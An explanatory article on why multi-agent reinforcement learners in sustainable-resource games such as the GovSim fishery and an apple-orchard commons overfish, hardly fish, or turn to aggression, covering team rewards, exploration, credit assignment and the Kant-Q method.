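# Why multi-agent reinforcement-learning policies can fail to find viable cooperative strategies in sustainable-resource games

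## Shared renewable resources, learning agents, and what sustainable play requires

A sustainable-resource game is a simplified model of a fishery, a pasture, an aquifer or anything else that several users draw on and that replenishes only if they leave enough of it. Researchers use such games to study when people preserve a shared resource and when they ruin it, and more recently have used learning programs as the players. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents share an environment, and each learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Experimenters most often report failure through overuse, in which the agents exhaust the resource. Sometimes the agents instead take so little that the resource survives but hardly any of them benefit from it. Researchers have studied this over-restraint less, and it passes many of the usual tests of cooperation.

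Agents in sustainable-resource games share what economists call a common-pool resource. Many can draw on it, keeping any of them out is difficult, and each unit that one user takes is gone for the rest. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) give examples including fisheries, groundwater, grazing land, irrigation systems and access to geosynchronous orbit.

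### A lake with five boats

One such game, the fishery in GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), is small enough to work through by hand. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether agents run by language models can sustain a shared resource. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) later rebuilt the fishery for reinforcement learners in *Kant-Q*.

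Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, and the simulation removes all five catches at once. If the requests exceed the fish available, the simulation hands out the fish one ton at a time, each to a random agent whose request is still unfilled. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently. A run lasts twelve months.

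The *stock* is what the lake holds now. The *yield* is what the group can take each month without shrinking the stock. Piatti and colleagues call the yield the sustainability threshold and define it as

f(t) = max { x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) },

where h(t) is the stock in month t, x is the group's total catch and g is the regrowth rule. Because the fish double, the answer is always half the stock. A full lake yields 50 tons a month, or 10 for each agent. A lake of 60 tons yields only 30.

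Regrowth is small when the stock is very low or close to the limit. The lake gains 10 tons if the fishers leave 10 in the water, and 50 if they leave 50. If they leave 90, only 10 more fit under the 100-ton limit, and if they leave all 100, the lake gains nothing. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces this pattern to Schaefer's 1954 fishery model, in which the sustainable harvest is largest when the stock is half of what the water can carry. Over-restraint therefore saves nothing once the lake is full, because fish left uncaught this month do not become extra fish next month.

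An agent can gain by taking more than 10 tons because it keeps the whole extra catch but bears only part of the resulting loss. Suppose the group takes its 50 tons and one agent takes one more. The remaining 49 tons double to 98, and the group must catch two tons less next month to bring the lake back to full stock. Someone fishing alone would lose two tons to gain one. With five agents, one gets the extra ton, while each loses 0.4 tons if they share the loss evenly. Perolat and colleagues give the general rule from economic theory that users keep taking as long as the next unit brings them more than their own share of the damage. One careful agent can't save the lake. If the other four each ask for 25 tons, an agent that holds back saves no fish and ends up with none.

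In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Hardin (1968) made the argument with herdsmen who share a pasture. Each herdsman gains the full value of one more animal and bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so he keeps adding animals. "Ruin is the destination toward which all men rush," Hardin concluded. In a later Econlib article, *Tragedy of the Commons*, he applied the prediction to an "unmanaged commons", so a managed one might avoid ruin.

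### How agents learn what to catch

A reinforcement learner usually starts with no knowledge of how the lake works. It acts more or less at random, observes what follows, and changes its *policy*, the rule that gives its action (or the odds of each action) in every situation it can observe. In the fishery, a policy gives a catch for each stock level. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, here the tons it caught.

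A good policy has to adjust the catch to the stock, because catching nothing allows larger catches later when a lake is depleted but wastes that month's catch when it is full. If the stock has fallen to 20 tons and nobody fishes, it grows to 40, then 80, then 100 tons, and from the fourth month on the group can take 50 tons a month. If the group instead takes half the stock each month from the start, it gets 10 tons a month indefinitely.

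Agents in these experiments do not simply go after the next reward. They try to maximise a *discounted* sum of all the rewards to come,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, ten tons a month for ever are worth 100 tons today, five times the 20 tons that each agent gets if all five empty a full lake at once. At γ = 0.4 they are worth less than 17, and five agents that impatient would do better to empty it. Selfishness alone therefore does not settle the lake's fate. In the dynamic models that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review, selfish users run a stock down when they give the future too little weight, and they can preserve it when they give it enough.

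Both Bharadwaj and colleagues and Perolat and colleagues use *Q-learning*. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted sum it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards a target,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the state s′ where it has landed. Say an agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, the lake refills, and the agent's best estimate for a full lake currently stands at 80. With γ at 0.9 the target is 10 + 0.9 × 80 = 82. To find out what other catches would bring, the agent acts at random on some share of its steps, the *exploration rate*. On the rest it takes the action with the highest estimate.

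All of this was designed for one agent. The simplest way to train five is to run five copies side by side. Each is an *independent learner*, which learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024), a review for cognitive scientists, describes this as the decentralised setting and points out that the agents' learning is interdependent, since each affects what the others observe and earn.

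When an agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, its learning target depends on what the other four agents do. If they also catch 10 tons each, the lake refills and the target is 82. If they ask for 30 each, the lake ends up dead and the target is about 10. The learner gets very different results for the same stock and action, and nothing in its observations explains the difference. The others' catches vary partly because they are learning, which changes their policies over time, and partly because they are exploring. An agent trying out catches at random can wreck a lake that its own policy would have preserved.

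To encourage cooperation, designers can replace each agent's individual reward, its own catch, with a *team reward*, the group's total or average catch, which is the same for every agent. With an average, the extra ton from the earlier example adds 0.2 tons to its taker's reward but subtracts 0.4, so the agent no longer has an incentive to take it. However, the team reward carries little information about the agent's own actions and none about who got the fish.

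### Twelve months, scored five ways

Three groups of five agents each start with a full lake. In the first group, each agent takes 10 tons of fish a month, the lake refills every time, and after a year each agent has 120 tons. In the second, all five agents take as much as they can in the first month. Each gets about 20 tons, and the fish stock collapses. In the third, nobody fishes, so at the end of the year the lake is full but no agent has any fish. If groups are judged only on whether the lake survived, the third group does as well as the first.

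The table adds three patterns of play and scores all six on measures that researchers use in experiments with the fishery. Efficiency is the group's catch as a share of the 600 tons it could have taken over the year. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so 1 means equal catches. Over-usage, in the version Bharadwaj and colleagues use, is the fraction of individual monthly catches that exceed an equal share of the yield.

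| Monthly play from a full lake | Months survived | Year's catch per agent | Efficiency | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10 tons | 12 | 120 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Each takes 20 tons | 1 | 20 | 17% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Nobody fishes | 12 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| Each takes 1 ton | 12 | 12 | 10% | 1.0 | 0% |
| One takes 30, four take 5 | 12 | 360 for one, 60 for the rest | 100% | 0.6 | 20% |
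| One takes 50, four take nothing | 12 | 600 for one, 0 for the rest | 100% | 0.2 | 20% |

A group that takes one ton each gets a perfect score on survival, equality and over-usage while it forgoes nine-tenths of the fish. Only efficiency gives it away. An agent that takes the entire yield beside four that take nothing leaves survival and efficiency perfect, and there it is equality that drops. (Equality has no value at all for the group that never fishes, since the formula divides by the total catch.)

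Perolat and colleagues note that no single number can track how a group is doing when its members' interests partly conflict, and Piatti and colleagues follow them in reporting several measures. Piatti and colleagues also state that taking too little wastes the resource, which shorter definitions of cooperation leave out. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which reruns the GovSim experiments, defines cooperation as extracting the resource over time without depleting it, so a group whose members took only one ton each would meet the definition.

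### The right total, an agreed split, and a response

The failures in the table point to three things that a group needs if its play is to last and be worth something.

To fish sustainably, the agents together have to catch about half the stock each month when the lake is full, and less or nothing for a while when it is low. They can fail by catching too much or too little. Bharadwaj and colleagues found the second failure in team-rewarded agents, which kept the stock alive but caught only about 2 tons each in a whole year.

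The group also needs an agreed split, because five agents can divide fifty tons in many ways and an agent that knows only the total does not know how much to take. If every agent leaves the catch to the others, nothing is caught, and if each requests the whole yield, the requests total 250 tons. Equal shares are the obvious solution, though agents could also take turns. With less exploration, some of the team-rewarded learners came close to the right total but divided it unevenly, as one would expect when the reward depends only on the total. People in real fisheries often settle the split without counting tons. Hertz and colleagues note that the rules of long-lasting fisheries mostly concern where, when and how to fish, and much less often how much.

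Sustainable play also requires a response to agents that break the agreement. Suppose one agent goes from 10 tons to 30. If the other four carry on at 10, the group takes 70 tons, the remaining 30 double to 60, and in the second month the same requests exceed the stock and exhaust it. If the four cut back to 5 tons each, the lake survives and the exploiter takes six times as much as each of them. Unconditional restraint leads to one of these two outcomes, and neither leaves the exploiter worse off than the others. Hardin's article for Econlib describes how, among people, some of those who held back tend to see that they are losing out and start grabbing too.

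An algorithm can meet the first two requirements without meeting the third. The agents that Bharadwaj and colleagues designed learn to take exactly 10 tons each, but the researchers acknowledge that the method does not detect or punish a defector. In their version of the fishery, a policy depends only on the fish stock, so an agent can react when the stock falls but cannot tell who is overfishing. Language-model agents in the original GovSim can see one another's catches and discuss them. Even so, the resource lasted the full year less often when Piatti and colleagues placed a profit-seeking newcomer among four such agents.

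Human communities often manage all of this. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied resources that their users had sustained for a long time, and her findings are the standard reply to Hardin. A summary table, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, lists what such arrangements have in common. They clearly define the resource's boundaries and who may use it. Their rules match each user's allocation to local conditions, and most people subject to the rules have a say in changing them. Monitors are users or answer to them, and rule-breakers are likely to face sanctions that depend on the seriousness of the offence. The reinforcement learners in the fishery have no such arrangements. They decide only how much to catch, so they could punish one another only by fishing more, which damages the lake for everybody.

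### Restraint, motive and strategy

Calling an agent cooperative because it takes little can conflate restraint, a prosocial motive and a viable cooperative strategy. An agent shows *restraint* when it is observed to take less than it could have. It has a *prosocial motive* when its own objective gives weight to others' rewards, as it does by construction under a team reward. A *viable cooperative strategy* is a joint way of playing that sustains the stock, gives every agent a worthwhile return and holds up when an agent deviates. Whether one agent's rule belongs to such a strategy depends on the rules the others follow.

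Restraint does not require a prosocial motive. Piatti and colleagues observe that even a purely selfish agent has to hold back now to protect its own later catches. An agent may also take little because it has never learned that fishing earns reward. Restraint alone is not a viable strategy, as shown by the four agents in the table who live on 5 tons alongside an exploiter.

A prosocial motive does not always produce restraint. If a team-rewarded agent fishes a full lake with four partners that take nothing, it does best for the group by catching all 50 tons, five times an equal share. If all five agents reason this way, each expecting the others to abstain, they request 250 tons in total and the fish stock collapses within the month.

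Viable strategies also don't require a cooperative motive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite the folk theorems of game theory, according to which selfish players can sustain mutually beneficial behaviour if future consequences matter enough to them. They do so through *reciprocity*, in which each player's restraint depends on what others have done. A reciprocating agent may sometimes show less restraint than an unconditional one, because it responds to overfishing by catching more itself. Whether this retaliation protects the fish stock or wipes it out depends on how fast the stock regrows and how the exploiter reacts.

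Hertz and colleagues note that cooperation may consist of a whole sequence of small actions, with no single moment that separates it from defection, which makes it harder to infer a strategy from behaviour. The fishery is simpler than the environments they have in mind, but it has a similar problem. Two groups can follow different rules, one that would drive off an exploiter and one that would let it profit, yet both take 10 tons each for twelve months and have identical catch records until somebody overfishes.

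## A simulated fishery where team-rewarded agents hardly fish

The clearest reported case of over-restraint comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who trained several kinds of learner in their version of the GovSim fishery. Their group of five team-rewarded agents caught about 2 tons each in a year.

Each agent chose its monthly catch from eight options: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tons. It observed only the stock, so its policy fitted in a table with one estimate for each catch at each of eleven stock levels. Training lasted a million monthly steps at a discount factor of 0.9, restarting from a random stock every twelve months. The researchers then turned off exploration and had the agents fish for a year, starting with a full lake and always taking the catch with the highest estimate. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results.

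| Five agents trained with | Exploration rate | Request at full lake (tons) | Months survived | Year's catch per agent (tons) | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.5 | 48.4 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 99% |
| Friend-Q | 0.5 | 42.4 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 99% |
| Team reward | 0.5 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 2 | 0.84 | 0% |
| Team reward | 0.3 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 62 | 0.63 | 4% |
| Team reward | 0.1 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 113 | 0.70 | 16% |
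| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 0.5 | 26.2 | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 | 62% |
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 1.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 | 0% |

Overuse is again the more common failure. Independent learners, each rewarded with its own catch, requested about 48 tons and emptied the lake in the first month. Lowering the exploration rate to 0.1 helped only slightly, as they still requested 43 tons. Friend-Q, an older algorithm, also overfished, but for a different reason. Each Friend-Q agent estimates the value of every combination of the five agents' catches (32,768 combinations at each stock level), finds the one that is best for itself, and chooses its own catch from that combination. Each agent does best when it fishes heavily and the other four abstain, so all five fish heavily.

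The average of 2 tons for the team-rewarded agents at exploration rate 0.5 overstates how much most of them fished. It covers 25 agents, five in each of five runs. Requests come in steps of 5 tons, so an average request of 0.2 tons means that one agent asked for 5 tons and the other 24 asked for nothing. The equality score of 0.84 fits this reading, since it is exactly the average if the four runs without any catch count as perfectly equal and the run with one fisher scores 0.2. In groups of ten trained the same way, nobody fished in any run, and those groups survived twelve months with an equality of 1.00 and no over-usage.

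### Leaving room for random catches

Bharadwaj and colleagues note that the team-rewarded agents' results depend heavily on the exploration rate, but they do not explain why. The explanation below is an inference from their published settings.

A catch picked at random from the eight options averages 21.25 tons. At an exploration rate of 0.5, each of the five agents makes a random catch about every other month, so together they take about 53 tons a month this way. A full lake can replace only 50 tons a month. Random fishing alone therefore overfishes the lake slightly in an average month, and any deliberate catch adds to the damage. Under a team reward, that damage lowers every agent's reward, so the deliberate catch with the highest estimate is close to zero. When the researchers switch exploration off, the random fishing stops, but the estimates in the agents' tables don't change. The agents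 therefore keep choosing catches close to zero, even though the lake could support larger ones without the random fishing.

The same reasoning predicts what the agents should learn at other exploration rates. Each agent's share of the yield is 10 tons. If it fishes at random on a share ε of its steps and deliberately takes c tons on the rest, its average catch matches that share when

21.25ε + (1 − ε)c = 10.

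At a rate of 0.1, five agents take about 11 tons at random. That leaves 39 tons for their deliberate catches, or just under 9 tons each. The next table compares the predictions with the requests that Bharadwaj and colleagues report in their appendix.

| Exploration rate | Predicted deliberate catch | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 28.1 |
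| 0.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18.8 |

The calculation fits the results closely for five agents at all three rates and for ten agents at two of them. It does not explain why ten agents at a rate of 0.3 asked for only 2.5 tons. It also fails for 200 agents, for reasons explained below.

The sum is also a simplification. Q-learning calculates its target as if the agent will take its best action next month, so an agent's estimates account for the other four agents' exploration but not its own. At a rate of 0.5, those four take an average of 42.5 tons a month at random, which would leave each agent room to take about 2.5 tons deliberately. But the smallest catch above zero is 5 tons, and the random total varies widely. Overfishing is also worse than underfishing, because a collapse ends all later catches. If the other four fish only when they explore, an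 agent that takes 10 tons from a full lake instead of none raises the chance of a collapse that month from about 6% to about 10%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also ran a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, which serves as a useful control. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. Cooperating raises the team average whatever the partner does (3 against 2.5 if the partner cooperates, 2.5 against 1 if it defects). A partner's random moves therefore cannot change which action is better for the team, and team-rewarded agents at a rate of 0.5 learned always to cooperate. In the fishery, an agent's best catch depends on how much the others take, so their random moves can change which action is best.

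*Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this difficulty "alter-exploration" and lists it among the standard problems of independent learners. If each of n agents explores at a rate ε, the chance that at least one is exploring at a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For five agents, that is 41% when ε is 0.1 and 97% when ε is 0.5. The agents that learned to abstain had hardly ever experienced a month in which every agent followed its own policy instead of exploring.

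Another problem on the same list, "shadowed equilibria", occurs when agents are stuck in a poor joint policy that they can improve only if all of them change at once. This doesn't explain the idle fishers, because once exploration stops, any one of them could raise the group's average from zero to 10 tons a month by asking for 50 tons, even if the others stayed idle. They stay idle because learning has also stopped, and the policies they learned were suited to the noisier conditions during exploration.

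If so, agents that keep learning while the exploration rate falls gradually to zero should start fishing again, provided their learning updates have not become too small by then. Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the rate fixed during each training run, so their results do not test this. Lowering the rate gradually would still not determine how the agents divide the catch, because the team reward would depend only on the total.

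### Two hundred agents and the problem of credit

With 200 agents, the same team reward leads to overuse. The lake still holds twenty tons per agent and each agent explores as often as before, so at an exploration rate of 0.5 the best deliberate catch should still be close to zero. Instead, the agents asked for 18.8 tons each, and the lake died after 5.4 months on average. At a rate of 0.1, they asked for 28.1 tons each, and it died in the first month.

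The likely cause is *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which agent's action produced a shared reward. If one agent raises its catch from 10 tons to 50 and the lake can supply it, the team average rises by 8 tons in a group of five but by only 0.2 tons in a group of 200. The other agents' random catches also move the average. At an exploration rate of 0.5, if the others fish only when exploring, the standard deviation of this noise is about 6 tons for a group of five and 1.1 tons for a group of 200. One agent's effect is therefore larger than the noise in the small group but less than a fifth of it in the large one. An agent in the large group would need about fifty times as many tries to detect its effect equally clearly.

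The damage an agent does to the lake is even harder to notice, because the simulation records the stock in whole tons per agent. When 200 agents share the lake, an agent that chooses 50 tons instead of 0 lowers the remaining stock by only a quarter of a ton per agent, which usually leaves the next recorded stock unchanged. An agent choosing at random among the eight catches would request 21.25 tons on average. The 200 agents' requests are not far from that average, which suggests that they have barely learned which catch is better.

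Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the general form of the problem for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the odds of each action directly instead of keeping a table of values. The variance of agent i's estimate of how to improve its policy is roughly

Var(ĝᵢ) ≈ σ²(self) + (N − 1)σ²(others).

The first term comes from the agent's own exploration and the second from everyone else's. The second term dominates as the number of agents N grows. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports the same growth in teams of language models, where a shared reward gives each agent "every other agent's luck". A less noisy signal did not improve training in teams of three, but in teams of nine, agents trained on an estimate of their own contribution outperformed otherwise identical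 agents trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

An agent that cannot measure its own contribution may stop contributing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem and illustrate it with a two-player football team rewarded for goals. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting and never improves. They saw this pattern in experiments where a single learner controlled both players. Separate learners that share a team reward have a related difficulty, because some of their rewards come from teammates' actions that they cannot see. The paper cites a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier in which two independent Q-learners failed to solve a game with three actions each and no changing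 state, because neither could tell the other's exploration from chance.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes laziness more broadly, as complacency that can set in when agents cannot determine what they contribute to a joint reward. The idle fishers resemble lazy agents in that their inactivity helped the team during training. But in the football example a teammate keeps scoring, while almost all the fishers stopped at once because they were reacting correctly to one another's noise.

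The difference matters for the choice of remedy. Yang and Liu review the main ways of giving each agent a more personal signal. *Difference rewards* compare the team's result with what it would have been without the agent's action, which takes access to the reward function or a simulator. *Counterfactual baselines* make a similar comparison with a learned estimate. *Value decomposition*, the approach of Sunehag and colleagues, splits the team's value into a part for each agent, in the simplest version

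Q(team) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N,

where each part depends only on what that agent observes and does. A sum like this cannot describe the fishery exactly, because the harm done by an extra 10 tons depends on whether the others have taken 40 tons or 90. Yang and Liu object that in all three approaches the noise still grows with the number of agents. Their alternative adds a term that steers each agent towards an efficient state worked out from a known model of the system. They report fast learning with up to 1,500 agents in cloud scheduling and power dispatch, where such models exist.

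Better credit assignment would probably help 200 agents learn that their catches are ruining the lake, but it would not stop five agents from fishing too little. Even an agent that could measure its own effect perfectly would find that the others' random catches leave it almost no room to fish at an exploration rate of 0.5. If anything, 200 agents with better credit assignment would also learn to stop fishing. At the same exploration rate, 100 agents nearly stopped. The lake survived all year, the average catch was 12 tons, and a few agents took most of it (equality was 0.14).

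### Learning only from what everyone did

Bharadwaj and colleagues designed Kant-Q around the question "what if everyone did this?", which philosophers associate with Kant. Psychologists call this reasoning *universalisation*. A 2020 moral psychology study, *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, proposes that people instead ask, "What if everyone felt free to do that?" This version accounts for how many people would want to do something, so it doesn't make becoming a dentist wrong just because society would collapse if everyone became one. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a later review, describes the study's fishing case, in which a new hook is harmless if a few people use it but ruins the lake if many do. Adults and children judged such problems in line with universalisation.

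Kant-Q uses the literal version of the question. It looks for a *simple Kantian equilibrium*, the policy that each agent would most want all agents to follow. The literal version works in the fishery because every agent has the same options and interests. Bharadwaj and colleagues limit their claims to such symmetric games and acknowledge that "everyone takes the same action" may have no useful meaning when agents' positions differ.

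A Kant-Q agent keeps one estimate for each combination of stock level and *common* catch, that is, everybody taking 0, everybody taking 5, and so on. After each step it learns its own reward, the new stock and a "match bit", which is 1 if all agents chose the same catch and 0 otherwise, but it never sees the other agents' individual catches. It updates its estimate for the chosen catch, in the usual Q-learning way, only if the bit is 1.

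With a full lake and a discount factor of 0.9, taking 10 tons each month is worth 100 tons today, as before. Taking 5 this month and 10 every month after is worth 95, and skipping this month is worth 90. If everyone takes 15, the remaining 25 tons grow to 50 and the group has to rest for a month, which makes the choice worth 96. Any larger common request empties the lake and is worth 20. An agent that has learned these values correctly therefore picks 10 tons.

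Kant-Q converges because the other agents' learning cannot distort what an agent learns from a matched step. The expected reward and the next stock depend only on the present stock and the common catch, so the others affect only how often matches happen. In effect, each agent is solving the same one-player problem, in which choosing 10 tons means that everyone takes 10. A 1994 theorem by Tsitsiklis guarantees that Q-learning solves such problems if the agent keeps returning to every entry in its table and its updates shrink at a suitable rate. The argument relies on discounting, which makes errors shrink with repetition. If the current estimates are wrong by at most 10 tons, for example, the targets computed from them are wrong by at most 9 on average.

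In practice, the rarity of matches limits learning. When five agents explore independently at a rate of 0.5, the chance that all of them choose a particular catch that none currently prefers is (0.5/8)⁵, about one in a million. The agents had a million training steps in total, spread over the different stock levels, so most entries would never have received an update. The agents asked for 26 tons, and the fish stock usually collapsed. With ten agents, it lasted 1.2 months on average.

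*Shared exploration* removes the bottleneck. Before training, the agents agree on a seed for their random-number generators, so they all draw the same random catch at every step. Every step is then a match, and each catch comes up one time in eight. After training, they all switch to the catch with the highest estimate. With shared exploration, Kant-Q agents learned to take exactly 10 tons each in groups of 5, 10, 100 and 200.

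It is less clear how much of that success comes from the learning rule. With a shared seed the match bit is always 1, so during training Kant-Q makes the same updates as ordinary Q-learning. Independent learners given the same seed should learn the same table, even with purely selfish rewards. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the competing algorithms only independent exploration, so the shared seed may explain as much of the gap between 2 tons and 120 as universalisation does. The seed also removes the cause of over-restraint proposed above, since no agent has to leave room for another agent's random catch. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) instead uses shared information during play, on the premise that agents with uncorrelated policies either act too cautiously or deplete the resource.

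The match bit would be useful if agents kept learning while they acted separately. An ordinary learner would then start to learn that it gains by taking more than the others, while a Kant-Q agent would ignore the steps in which it did so.

As Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, an agent that learns only when the others' actions match its own is also exposed to defectors, because it learns nothing about any action the defector never plays. Suppose an agent that always asks for 50 tons is present during training. The others can match it only by asking for 50 too. At a full lake, their estimate for that catch would rise to about 20 while every other estimate stayed at its random starting value between 0 and 1, so the algorithm would lead them to ask for 50 as well. If the same agent arrived after training, the others would keep to the catch they had learned for each stock level and let it profit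 for as long as the fish lasted.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest testing whether the other agents reason the same way and falling back to the best selfish reply if they do not. They contrast Kant-Q with Foolproof Cooperative Learning, a 2020 method that does retaliate against deviators but needs value estimates for joint actions and a shared exploration seed.

### When exploration teaches agents to defect

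In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) found that exploration during training can also make agents more selfish. They placed 900 agents on a square grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent saw only its own and its neighbours' last moves, and its reward was its own average payoff. All 900 shared one neural network, which estimated the value of each action and learned from their pooled experiences.

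Weng and Lee controlled exploration with a "temperature" setting, which makes agents choose almost at random when it is high and nearly always choose the action with the higher estimated value when it is low. They lowered the temperature steadily over 95,000 training steps, then measured cooperation over 5,000 steps without learning, averaging over 30 random seeds. The more the agents had explored in training, the less they cooperated afterwards. Harsher payoffs for being exploited made the decline worse. Training remained stable and the estimates stayed within bounds, but the gap between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero.

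They report that the decline persists when agents act greedily in the test. However, they describe this check as setting the temperature to 1, which under their formula makes choices more random than the 0.1 used in the main test. The check therefore gives weaker support for the claim that the decline comes entirely from what the agents learned.

Weng and Lee blame the shared network, which has to fit conflicting experiences from agents in different surroundings and at different stages of training. Splitting the population into ten groups of 90, each with its own network, produced results that partly support this explanation. With the single network, rising exploration steadily narrowed the range of payoffs under which cooperation survived, while with separate networks that range partly recovered at high exploration. But the grouped agents cooperated so much less to begin with that the researchers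 had to set the threshold for surviving cooperation at 15% instead of 55%. Telling the agents both the current temperature and how far training had progressed brought a clearer improvement, with cooperation holding steady or rising slightly as exploration increased. The temperature alone helped at lower levels of exploration but did harm at high ones.

More exploration can weaken the incentive to cooperate during training even when the payoffs stay fixed. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gives a higher immediate payoff, so a selfish agent gains from cooperating only if its neighbours respond to it later, and neighbours who act partly at random respond less reliably. Weng and Lee argue that incentives cannot explain the fall in cooperation because it occurs even with fixed payoffs, but this does not quite follow. The benefit of the extra signals also fits an explanation based on incentives,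 because an agent that knows how noisy its neighbours are can learn one rule for the noisy phase and another for the quiet one.

The shared network cannot explain the fishery result, because each agent there had its own table. Noise also had opposite effects in the two games. The team-rewarded fishers learned to take less than was good for the group, while the grid players, who were rewarded individually and had no stock to protect, learned to exploit one another.

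Exploration can also promote cooperation. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed two selfish learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma where any defection ruins the environment. Neither learner earns anything until the environment recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening at each step. When the learners gave future rewards enough weight, weak exploration left two stable outcomes, and about half of all starting policies led to cooperation. Moderate exploration weakened established habits of defection, and every starting policy then led to cooperation. Stronger exploration also weakened the preference for cooperating. The agents in this model never stop exploring, whereas the fishers ended up idle because they kept the rule they had learned under noise after training ended and the noise disappeared.

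## The apple commons: untrained agents look cooperative, trained ones do not

In the fishery, a random action was usually a catch, so exploration depleted the lake. In the apple orchard that Perolat and colleagues built, a random action was usually a step or a turn that picked nothing, so untrained agents left the orchard healthy. It collapsed only after the agents had learned to harvest well.

### Apples that regrow only near other apples

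Twelve agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can step in four directions, turn, stand still or fire a beam. An agent hit by the beam disappears from the game for 25 steps. The hit brings no direct reward or penalty, but aiming takes the shooter time. The orchard resets after 1,000 steps.

The chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of its spot.

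| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Picking one apple from a dense cluster therefore reduces the group's future harvest only slightly, while picking the last apple in a patch stops regrowth there until the reset. As in the full lake, leaving every apple in place gains nothing, because a new apple needs an empty square. Unlike in the lake, the damage depends on where agents harvest as well as how much. If two agents pick the same number of apples, the one that finishes off sparse patches does far more damage than the one that thins out dense ones.

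The agents are independent learners that use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network, rather than the table used in the fishery, estimates the value of each action from what the agent sees. The discount factor is 0.99, so an apple collected a hundred steps from now is worth about 37% as much as one collected now.

Perolat and colleagues score each group on four measures:

- *Efficiency* is the total number of apples that the agents pick, divided by the number of steps.
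- *Equality* is the same measure as in the fishery. To calculate it, take the difference in apples between every agent and every other, add up these differences (counting each pair in both directions), divide by twice the number of agents times the group's total, and subtract the result from one.
- *Sustainability* is the average step at which an agent picks its apples, averaged over the agents.
- *Peace* is the average number of agents in play at each step. With twelve agents it is 12 if nobody gets hit.

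A group that picks steadily for the whole episode scores about 500 on sustainability, and one that strips the orchard in the first hundred steps scores below 100. But agents that each pick one apple every hundred steps would also score about 500. As in the fishery, only their efficiency score would show that they pick too few apples.

### Wandering, stripping and shooting

Perolat and colleagues call roughly the first 900 training episodes *naivety*. The agents wandered around and picked apples when they came across them, slowly enough for the apples to grow back. Efficiency was close to the highest level it would reach. The agents found no benefit in firing the beam and soon stopped using it, so peace rose. They had not yet learned to harvest quickly, but an observer who saw only the healthy stock, the large harvest and the lack of conflict could easily mistake this for cooperation. Sustainability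 was already falling as the agents learned to head for dense patches.

The *tragedy* began at about episode 900. The agents harvested as fast as they could, and by about halfway through an episode no apples were left to regrow. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. Part of the change may be due to reduced exploration, since the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.1 during training. Either way, the apples had lasted in earlier episodes because the agents moved inefficiently.

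Yields began to recover at about episode 1,500, the start of what Perolat and colleagues call *maturity*. When apples were scarce, agents learned to shoot a rival before it could take a contested apple. They then learned to shoot when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. With more agents in time-out, fewer were picking at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back. To keep six of twelve agents out of play, for example, the rest would need to land about one hit every four steps. When the researchers removed the time-out beam, the trained agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

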